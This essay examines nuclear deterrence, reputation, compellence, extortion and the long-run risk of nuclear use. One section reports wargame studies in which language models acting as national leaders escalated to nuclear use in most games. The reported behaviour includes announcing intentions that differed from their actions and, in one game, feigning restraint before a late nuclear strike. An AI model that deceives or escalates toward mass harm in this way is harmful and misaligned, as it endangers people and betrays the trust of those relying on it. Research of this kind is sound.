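Fighting in the first town costs the store 1 and protects its income of about 32 from the next 16 towns, so it is worth doing even if the store has only a 4 percent chance of staying in business. In an all-out war, *C*, the loss from retaliating, includes most of what the defender still has. If *C* is 1,000 and the reputation would be worth 100, retaliating for the sake of reputation would not be worthwhile even if the defender were certain to survive. Other countries might draw lessons from the retaliation, but the defender would probably not survive to benefit.

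After a limited strike, by contrast, a country that answered one warhead with one warhead could expect to go on dealing with its opponent, so it would have reason to care what the opponent learned from its response. Reputation is therefore most useful for smaller threats, where doubts like de Gaulle's are strongest. The largest threats have to depend on something else, such as the attacker's fear that the defender would retaliate in rage or confusion.

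No nuclear power has ever carried out a nuclear threat against another. In the chain-store game, when a rival stays out, the others learn nothing new about whether the store is strong, so they still put the chance at one in ten. A government that wants to look more resolute therefore has to show its resolve in some lesser matter.

During the Cold War, governments tried to protect their reputations for resolve. NIDS, the Japanese defense research institute, describes the Berlin and Cuban crises as partly a game of chicken, in which the side that took the greater risk extracted concessions. It notes that scholars often treat Vietnam as a classic case of using force to protect a reputation for resolve. In 1975, weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Gerald Ford sent in the marines, in part to show that the United States would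 still fight.

Some evidence suggests that opponents notice a state's actions. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* used machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963 and found that Soviet actions affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did.

But a government's willingness to take lesser actions is weak evidence that it would fight a nuclear war. By fighting in Korea, the United States showed that it would lose tens of thousands of soldiers for a distant country, but not that it would accept the destruction of New York. A government that treats every minor dispute as a test of its resolve will also have more crises, each of which could lead to war.

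### Whether leaders remember who backed down

Several political scientists doubt that all this effort achieves anything. Daryl Press tested whether leaders judge a threat by the other side's record of keeping its word or by its present power and interests. He found that during the crises of the late 1930s, German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies, and dismissed them once it favored Germany. Whether Britain and France had kept their past promises did not drive the German assessments.

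Press also studied how American officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev had repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, so if bluffing ruined credibility, the Americans should have been dismissing his threats by 1962. Press found no evidence that they predicted his behavior from those retreats. Dartmouth, his university at the time, has posted his remark that a threat backed by power and interest will be believed "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

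In August 1939, however, Hitler reportedly told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were worms. The remark was meant to reassure nervous generals, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it, but it does sound like a judgment based on past behavior.

*Reputation and International Politics* (Mercer, 1996) concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. The book uses a series of crises before the First World War to test deterrence theory against an idea from social psychology, that people tend to explain behavior they dislike by character and behavior they like by circumstances. If a country backs down, its adversary is pleased and attributes the retreat to the situation rather than to weakness. If the country stands firm, its adversary is annoyed and concludes that the country is stubborn by nature. On this account, a country can gain a reputation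 for resolve among its enemies but will rarely lose one by giving way.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree, and they drew on much more evidence, a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and they assumed that the effect faded over ten years. They controlled for power, distance, alliances, forms of government and how often the target got into disputes.

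| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the country it had yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

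A change of leader did not wipe the record clean.

Their explanation of why Press missed this effect is persuasive. Before a crisis begins, a country's past has already shaped what an opponent thinks it cares about. Once the crisis starts, officials concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, and may never mention the old retreats that formed their opinion. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colonial possession. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would find no trace of that reasoning. The prediction was wrong, since Britain fought and won.

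An article in War on the Rocks, replying to the two scholars, accepts that a country's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but denies that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics do not rule out this view. Countries that yield may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. For example, their neighbors may have already known that they had little interest in the matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries with itself at different times. The effect remains, but interests can change from year to year.

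Their results on territory are the most relevant to nuclear threats. A country that had yielded over territory was far more likely to face a new territorial challenge, but yielding over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect. Lessons seem to carry over best between similar disputes, and no past dispute closely resembles an all-out nuclear attack. Backing down over a border may well invite another border dispute, but it is much less clear that standing firm over one makes anyone more afraid of nuclear retaliation.

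### The nuclear taboo

Reputation can also discourage a government from carrying out its threats. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against the first use of nuclear weapons has developed since 1945, and that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it. The United States fought North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, none of which had nuclear weapons, without using its own. Her evidence includes private statements by officials. In 1953, for example, Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, so they evidently felt constrained by a norm they did not share.

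T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls the norm a tradition instead. In his view, governments keep to it largely because a country that broke it would damage its standing and set a precedent that others might follow. This makes restraint a repeated game too, in which a government gives up what it could gain from a nuclear strike now to protect its standing and the tradition, which it expects to value later.

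The norm makes a threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons less credible if the challenger believes that moral revulsion or fear of disgrace would stop the defender from using them first. It weakens a threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack less, because it mainly concerns first use. A strong taboo would therefore reduce the risk of deliberate nuclear use, but it would also make nuclear weapons less useful for protecting allies.

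Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strong the taboo is among Americans. In a survey experiment published in 2013, respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and that the United States could attack it with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Different respondents read different estimates of each attack's chance of success. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both attacks had a 90 percent chance, but about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance.

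If there were a taboo in the strict sense, the nuclear option would be unthinkable, and support for it would not rise so steeply with its effectiveness. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons seemed to fear mainly that it would set a precedent, which might lead other countries to use them against the United States or its allies. These findings fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) later asked survey respondents about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare the United States an invasion expected to kill 20,000 of its soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the strike, even when they read that it would kill two million civilians.

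These results do not show that a president would order a nuclear strike. The respondents had no responsibility for the consequences and no advisers or allies arguing with them, and Tannenwald's case is mostly about what officials felt, not the public. But the experiments make it hard to rely on public revulsion to prevent a nuclear strike when it looks useful and the target cannot retaliate. Fear of setting a precedent also restrains only those who expect to live with the consequences. A government that thinks it is about to fall, like the store in its last town, has no later encounters to consider.

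### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, act in crises of this kind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random accident sometimes made a chosen action more extreme.

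At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as use, and after 18 percent of actions at or above the level of tactical use. The few threats that worked mostly came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

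All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Payne concludes that the models treated total annihilation, rather than first use, as the threshold to avoid.

A reputation for honesty did not help GPT-5.2 in games with no deadline. Its opponents trusted it to show restraint, so they escalated, and it lost all four games it played against other models. In games with a known deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, with the deadline at turn 20. The chain-store game leads to a similar prediction, since a reputation for restraint is of little use when almost no turns remain. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scenarios with deadlines also had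 different stakes.

The game's rules explain much of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession moved closer to losing. Nuclear use reduced both sides' forces, but the scoring had no penalty comparable to the loss of a society, except when both sides chose all-out war at the same time. The models also read that the opposing leader was dangerous or desperate to look strong, and in some scenarios they read that their opportunity might never return.

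The 25 percent figure is also a poor measure of deterrence because Payne counted how often the opponent retreated, which is closer to compellence. An opponent that stayed where it was would not count as a success. The 268 actions also came from only 21 games, so they amount to far fewer than 268 independent tests.

The games are weak evidence about people. Payne ran no human players under the same rules, and he suggests that the models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that the human record may look reassuring only because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on the norm. The games cannot distinguish between these explanations. They are also weak evidence about newer models, because the three systems tested, all from one period, differed sharply from each other, and their behavior changed sharply under a deadline.

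*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts, asking every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. They recommended actual use far less often, and the highest rate was 1.9 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

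The two sets of results differ more than they would if models used nuclear weapons at a fixed rate. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one use, but Payne observed it in 95 percent. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but a contest that rewards the higher bidder probably explains more.

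Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options had changed. A reputation is useful only if past choices help to predict the next one, so an opponent can learn little from the past choices of a model that answers the same question inconsistently.

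## What nuclear threats have prevented and what they have failed to extract

Nuclear weapons have mostly protected what their owners and allies already had. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about a different kind of threat, in which Alice wants resources that Bob would otherwise keep. Evidence that nuclear deterrence works is therefore little help in judging whether extortion would work. The closest evidence comes from cases in which nuclear-armed states demanded that someone else do something.

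### Why it is harder to make someone act

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives several reasons why compelling an opponent is usually harder than deterring one. A state that wants to deter an attack can station troops on its border, announce what will happen if anyone crosses it, and wait. The opponent then has to make the move that starts the war. A state that wants to compel has to start something itself, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign, and keep it up until the opponent gives in.

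Compellence also needs a deadline. A demand not to invade can stand for decades, but a demand to withdraw has no force unless the threatener sets a date. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply, and if it is too long, the target can wait and hope. Once a deadline passes without consequences, as Khrushchev's did over Berlin, the demand is weaker than before.

Complying is also more humiliating when a threat demands an action, such as a withdrawal, because the government visibly backs down. A government threatened only against crossing a border can stay on its side and claim that it never meant to cross.

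A government that makes a concession under nuclear threat may also have to make another. Deterrence requires the target to leave things as they are, so the target knows what it is agreeing to. A government that hands over one province cannot be sure the threatener will not demand the next, and it has just shown that it yields to threats. This problem is worst in extortion, because a threatener with no prior claim to what it takes has no natural limit on its demands.

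### Demands by states with nuclear weapons

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Because some threats came from several states at once, there were 242 pairs of challenger and target, and in 49 of them the challenger had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

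| | Nuclear challengers | Non-nuclear challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20 percent | 32 percent |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78 percent | 74 percent |
| Demands that concerned territory or leadership | 51 percent | 72 percent |

Demands by nuclear states succeeded only ten times. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After controlling for conventional power, the stakes and past conflicts, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that having nuclear weapons lowered the chance of success from 41 to 29 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nuclear weapons therefore gave no visible help, although the data do not show that having them makes demands less effective.

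In many of the failures, the target could have given up what was demanded with little loss. The United States could not get North Korea to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release the American embassy staff in 1979. Six of the failures were South African demands that neighboring countries stop supporting the African National Congress. These are less informative because South Africa had not admitted to having nuclear weapons, so its neighbors had less reason to think about them.

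Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the pattern to what nuclear weapons can and cannot do. The weapons can destroy a city, but they cannot free hostages or occupy a province, and a nuclear attack might ruin the thing the attacker wanted. A state that used them for gain would also face sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it. A government fighting for its survival might accept those consequences, but one making demands is rarely in such danger, and its target knows this.

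### The quarrel over superiority

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found instead that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them was more likely to prevail. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 such crises. His theory builds on brinkmanship, in which a side that has less to lose from a war can accept a higher risk of one. If both sides have 1 unit at stake, but the stronger side would lose 500 in a war and the weaker side 1,000, the stronger side will accept about twice as much risk.

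Sechser and Fuhrmann object to the data Kroenig used, a standard database of international crises, because about 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had demanded anything of the other. Studies of this kind also often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though the war happened because Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum.

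Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's results and called them "extremely unrobust" because reasonable changes to the coding or the statistical model made the effect disappear. Kroenig has defended his study, arguing that scholars have long accepted the database and that the finding passed many other checks.

A weakness of Sechser and Fuhrmann's method is that success rates do not measure bargaining power if stronger states ask for more. Suppose a strong state demands 80 percent of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 20 percent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains four times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related bias and found that nuclear states made fewer demands over territory or leadership, the issues that usually matter most. This suggests that nuclear states were not making more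 ambitious kinds of demands, but it does not show whether they asked for more within each kind.

Kyle Beardsley raises another problem in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book. Ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their threats may differ from other states' threats for reasons unrelated to the weapons. He adds that some results may depend on arbitrary choices, such as which side counts as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis, where the Soviet Union moved first by sending the missiles but the United States made the demand.

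*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the findings conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the answer changes with the cases a researcher includes. According to a commentary from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the argument depends on a few key cases, and the Congo is not one of them.

### Ten nuclear demands

Most of these studies test whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get its way, not whether threatening to use them does. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, in words or by visibly moving or testing its forces, to use nuclear weapons if it was refused. Only about 12 percent of the nuclear states' threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data qualify. Downes and Glaser find ten such threats since 1945.

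| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Did the threat succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | No, American economic pressure did more |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western allies | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western allies | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Yes, with American concessions |
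| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Stop asking for American and Soviet troops | No, Egypt probably had other reasons |
| 2001–2002 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | No, only superficial concessions |

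Three successes in ten cases is too small a sample to settle much. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so nuclear threats could be much less or much more effective than conventional ones.

The successes after 1945 were also modest. In August 1969 Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders heard about it, feared an attack and agreed to talks, but conceded nothing about the border. To end the 1962 missile crisis, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to Downes and Glaser, news of the American nuclear alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. He was afraid that an American invasion of the island would lead to nuclear war.

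Downes and Glaser think that the way a crisis develops explains much of the record. A target that expects a nuclear threat and cares little about the issue will give way before anyone makes the threat, so the targets that remain are the stubborn ones. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A surprise threat is different because the target has not already decided that the issue is worth the risk.

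None of the ten demands was for tribute. The Soviet demands over Berlin come closest, since they would have taken a valuable position from the Western allies, but they arose from a dispute over how to settle the Second World War. No nuclear state has openly threatened to destroy a distant country unless it handed over part of its income, so extortion has had almost no direct test. Governments may have expected such threats to fail, or they may not have wanted money on those terms, but the record does not show which.

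### Japan in 1945

The United States carried out one threat of mass destruction in 1945, against a country that could not retaliate in kind. On July 26 the Potsdam Declaration demanded that Japan surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". It did not mention the atomic bomb. American bombers were already burning Japanese cities, so Japan's leaders could reasonably have expected more such raids. Japan did not surrender, and on August 6 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast.

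Truman then threatened "a rain of ruin from the air". This was the first openly nuclear threat, and the United States partly carried it out three days later at Nagasaki, killing another 35,000 people. The Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria the same day. Japan accepted the Allied terms on August 15, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion did more to cause the surrender. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role.

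Japan's inability to retaliate removed the main risk of carrying out the threat, but it only partly explains the bombings. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union before 1949, or against North Vietnam at any time, though neither could have responded with nuclear weapons of its own. In 1945 the United States was already in a total war, it expected heavy losses in an invasion of Japan, and no norm against nuclear use existed. The case shows that a government will sometimes carry out such a threat when doing so looks useful and low-risk. It also shows how a vague threat can fail, since nobody in Tokyo knew what the Potsdam Declaration was threatening.

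### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 24, 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and December 17, 2024. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) thinks only one of them clearly deserved to be taken seriously.

Perkovich calls most of the others allusions, which remind people of nuclear war without threatening to start one, or gestures, which are moves of nuclear forces that the other side is meant to notice. He judges words by whether they come from the leader who can order a launch, whether they contain a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether it needs to act at once. He judges physical moves by whether they are secret, hard to detect and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and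 whether they fit an attack better than an effort to protect the weapons. Secrecy matters because a government that meant to attack would try to hide its preparations. On February 19, 2022, Putin attended an exercise of Russia's strategic forces that was filmed from many angles and shown widely in European media, and by Perkovich's test that publicity is a reason to worry less.

The exception came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in disorder. On September 21 Putin promised to defend Russia's territorial integrity with every weapon available and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told Biden that the chance of nuclear use was as high as 50 percent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt.

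At the end of that month Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson in November, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine had crossed Putin's line, if his words are taken literally. He may have been bluffing, or his real line may have been the loss of Crimea or the destruction of his army, neither of which happened. He had also made it easier to back down by saying in late October that Russia had only hinted at nuclear weapons in response to Western statements. A vague threat can remain in force after an apparent violation, because the threatener can deny that the line was crossed.

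Russia's threats did not make Ukraine stop fighting or keep its allies from sending weapons. They may have made those allies more cautious about which weapons they sent and when. NATO sent no combat troops, but Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine even before the invasion, so the later threats cannot fully explain their absence. Perkovich leaves aside how the targets responded, which he considers much harder to judge than what the threatener was doing.

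### Attacks that deterrence did not prevent

Nuclear deterrence also has limits. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces, although many governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power. Britain demanded that Argentina withdraw but made no nuclear threat, and had to send a fleet and an army to recover the islands.

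India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought for weeks to drive them out but kept its forces on its own side of the line. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked targets inside Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days. Trump said afterwards that he had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Perkovich cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. He finds no credible nuclear threat by either country's leaders at Kargil or in any of the five later crises.

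The *stability-instability paradox* is the idea that nuclear deterrence of large wars can encourage smaller attacks, because the attacker expects the victim not to escalate. Suppose nuclear retaliation would cost an attacker 1,000 units, while a full invasion would gain it 20 and a border raid would gain it 1. By the deterrence inequality, a 2 percent chance of retaliation is enough to prevent the invasion, and 0.1 percent is enough to prevent the raid. If the attacker puts the chance at 50 percent for the invasion and 0.01 percent for the raid, it will be deterred from invading but not from raiding. The victim could answer the raid with a conventional invasion, but if the raider also has nuclear weapons, the victim has to worry about nuclear retaliation too.

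This logic fits Kargil fairly well, since Pakistan could expect its nuclear arsenal to discourage a large Indian counterattack, but it does not fit the Falklands, because Argentina had no nuclear weapons and did not expect Britain to fight.

In all of these cases the attacker stopped far short of trying to destroy or conquer a nuclear state. No country has tried to do so since 1945, as one would expect if nuclear weapons deter the largest attacks. But the absence of such an attack is evidence of deterrence only where a country had the motive and the means to make one. Argentina could not have invaded Britain, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, mainly wanted to regain a foothold in the Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. The evidence is strongest for India and Pakistan, which have had both the motive and the means for a larger war several times since 1998 but have kept their fighting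 limited.

### What a counterthreat does to extortion

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses an example to show what extortion requires. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If she pressed it, Bob would lose 20 times as much as she would.

If *p* is the chance that Alice would press the button after a refusal, Bob loses $10,000 × *p* on average by refusing, so he should pay the $1,000 if he thinks *p* is more than 10 percent. If Alice has committed to pressing the button when Bob refuses, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making for her if the chance that he pays is more than one in three.

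Now suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after an attack, pressing her button costs Alice $2,500 and costs Bob $11,000, which would put him in debt. The ratio of Bob's loss to Alice's falls from 20 to 4.4. Alice now needs a greater than 71 percent chance that Bob will pay. If she thinks he would retaliate only half the time, that threshold falls to 60 percent.

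The counterthreat protects Bob only by discouraging Alice from making her threat. If she makes it anyway, he has slightly more to lose than he would without the counterthreat, so he should pay if *p* is more than about 9 percent.

Bob also has to consider whether paying will end the demands, which is Schelling's problem of assurance. Baumann points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so the real cost may be far more than $1,000. If every payment leaves an 80 percent chance of another demand of the same size, Bob should expect to pay $5,000 in all. Assuming that one refusal would settle the matter, he would then do better to refuse unless he thought *p* was more than 50 percent.

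Baumann concludes that extortion works well only if three conditions hold. The threatener must stand to gain a lot compared with what it could lose. The target must have little to gain by refusing compared with what it could lose. And carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than the threatener.

| | Threatener's possible gain is large compared with its loss | Target has little to gain by refusing compared with its possible loss | Threat hurts the target much more |
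|---|---|---|---|
| Two states with second-strike capabilities | No | Usually | No |
| A nuclear state making a limited demand on a non-nuclear one | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| The United States and Japan, 1945 | Yes | Doubtful, since Japan's leaders feared for the imperial system | Yes |

American demands on North Korea in 1968 and Iran in 1979 belong in the middle row. Releasing the prisoners would have hurt either government far less than a nuclear attack, and neither could have struck back with nuclear weapons. They refused anyway, probably because they saw that using nuclear weapons over a few dozen prisoners would do the United States far more harm than good. Their safety depended on that harm and on their ability to judge it correctly. A target would have neither protection against someone who could destroy it with little harm to themselves and prove they were willing to do so.

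## What the years without nuclear use show about the yearly risk

Nuclear-armed states have had many reasons not to carry out their threats, and by 2026 none had done so for 81 years. To turn that fact into a yearly risk, suppose the risk has always been the same number, *r*, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then

$$(1-r)^n.$$

A yearly risk of 10 percent would produce 81 straight years without nuclear use only about once in 5,000, so it can hardly be right. At 3.6 percent the chance is 5 percent, the usual statistical cutoff, so the record rules out any constant yearly risk above about 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. It is much weaker evidence for choosing among the values below that.

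| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of 1,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 percent | 5 percent | practically zero |
| 1 percent | 44 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Someone who began by thinking that yearly risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent were equally likely should now, after eight decades without nuclear use, give the lower figure a probability of about 68 percent. That is a small shift, given that the chance of avoiding nuclear use for 1,000 years is about 8,500 times higher at the lower figure. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without nuclear use, and ruling out 0.1 percent would take almost 3,000.

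Barrett and colleagues' rule for alarms, 1/(*n* + 2), gives a best guess of 1.2 percent a year. The rule assumes that every level of yearly risk is equally likely at the outset, which few people would have accepted even in 1945. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on very low and very high risks, halves the estimate to 0.6 percent.

### Which years count as evidence

Counting from 1945 makes deterrence look too safe, because only one country had the bomb for the first four years. In his chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, counts the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. That leaves 71 years and raises the upper limit on the yearly risk from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. A test of whether mutual assured destruction prevents war should probably start the count around 1970, which raises the limit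 to 5.2 percent. India and Pakistan have faced each other with tested weapons only since 1998, so for that pair the record does not rule out a yearly risk of 10 percent.

The risk also varies greatly from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it made up only 0.13 percent of that time. If the risk varies but the years are still independent, the 3.6 percent limit applies to the average yearly risk. That average is of little use for predicting future risk, which depends on how many more months like that one occur.

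It may make more sense to count crises rather than years. Suppose there have been five as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even if each had a 45 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did.

Consecutive years also share weapons, leaders and procedures. If a warning system has a hidden flaw that matters only in a severe crisis, twenty calm years do not test for it.

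### Why a low risk is not enough

Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that any constant yearly risk, however small, brings the chance of eventual nuclear use toward 100 percent over time. A standing threat can last indefinitely without being carried out only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

If the risk in year *t* is *r*ₜ, and the risks are small, the chance of getting through all the years up to *T* is approximately

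$$e^{-(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)}.$$

The long-run chance of survival depends on the sum in the exponent. It is zero if the sum grows without limit, but stays above zero if the sum approaches a finite total. The table shows four possible paths for the yearly risk, three of which start at 1 percent.

| Path of the yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
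| Stays at 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent | 0 |
| Stays at 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0 |
| Falls slowly: 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on | 50 percent | 9 percent | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 58 percent | 48 percent | 48 percent |

On the third path, the risk falls every year and eventually becomes tiny, but war is still certain in the end because the sum 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + … has no limit. On the fourth path, the sum never exceeds about 0.73, so war is not certain. But this path is demanding because the yearly risk would have to halve every 50 years, falling to one in a million after about 660 years, and keep halving after that.

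Uncertainty about the yearly risk does not change this. If the risk is constant but unknown, the chance of going indefinitely without nuclear use equals the chance that the risk is exactly zero. Under the assumption behind the 1.2 percent estimate, the chance of another *m* years without use is 82/(82 + *m*), which is about even for the next 81 years and 8 percent for the next 1,000. The 1,000-year chance is far higher than a known risk of 1.2 percent would give, because the true risk may be much lower, but the chance still falls toward zero as *m* grows.

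The sum can also be finite because the standoff ends. If the nuclear states disarmed in 2150 and nobody rearmed, the risk after that date would be zero. The threat would then have gone unexecuted because it ended, which does not show that it could have stood forever.

### Hellman's estimate

An estimate based only on the absence of war ignores how close the world came to it. Hellman compares the years since 1955 to coin tosses that all landed on tails, and he argues that a coin that wobbles on its edge before falling also tells us something about the risk. No passenger had died in a crash of the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, until July 2000, when a burst tire brought one down. But Concorde tires had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An engineer could have seen the danger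 before the crash by multiplying the probabilities of each step from tire failure to crash.

Hellman published a similar calculation for nuclear war in 2008. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout from his Stanford University course, explains it in plain language. He considers only crises over Cuba to keep the problem manageable.

| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis | Running product per year |
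|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 6 percent a year | Three such events between 1960 and 2010 | 6 percent |
| It becomes a major crisis | One third | One of the three did | 2 percent |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10 to 50 percent | Recollections of American officials | 0.2 to 1 percent |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10 to 50 percent | Judgment | 0.02 to 0.5 percent |

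The three events are the deployment of American missiles in Turkey that helped cause the 1962 crisis, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe.

The multiplication is correct, but the first two steps add less than they seem to. Three possible triggers in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found ten possible triggers instead of three, the first figure would have been 20 percent a year and the second would have been one tenth, but the product would still have been 2 percent. The rate is also imprecise because it rests on a single event. One crisis in 50 years is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with anything from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

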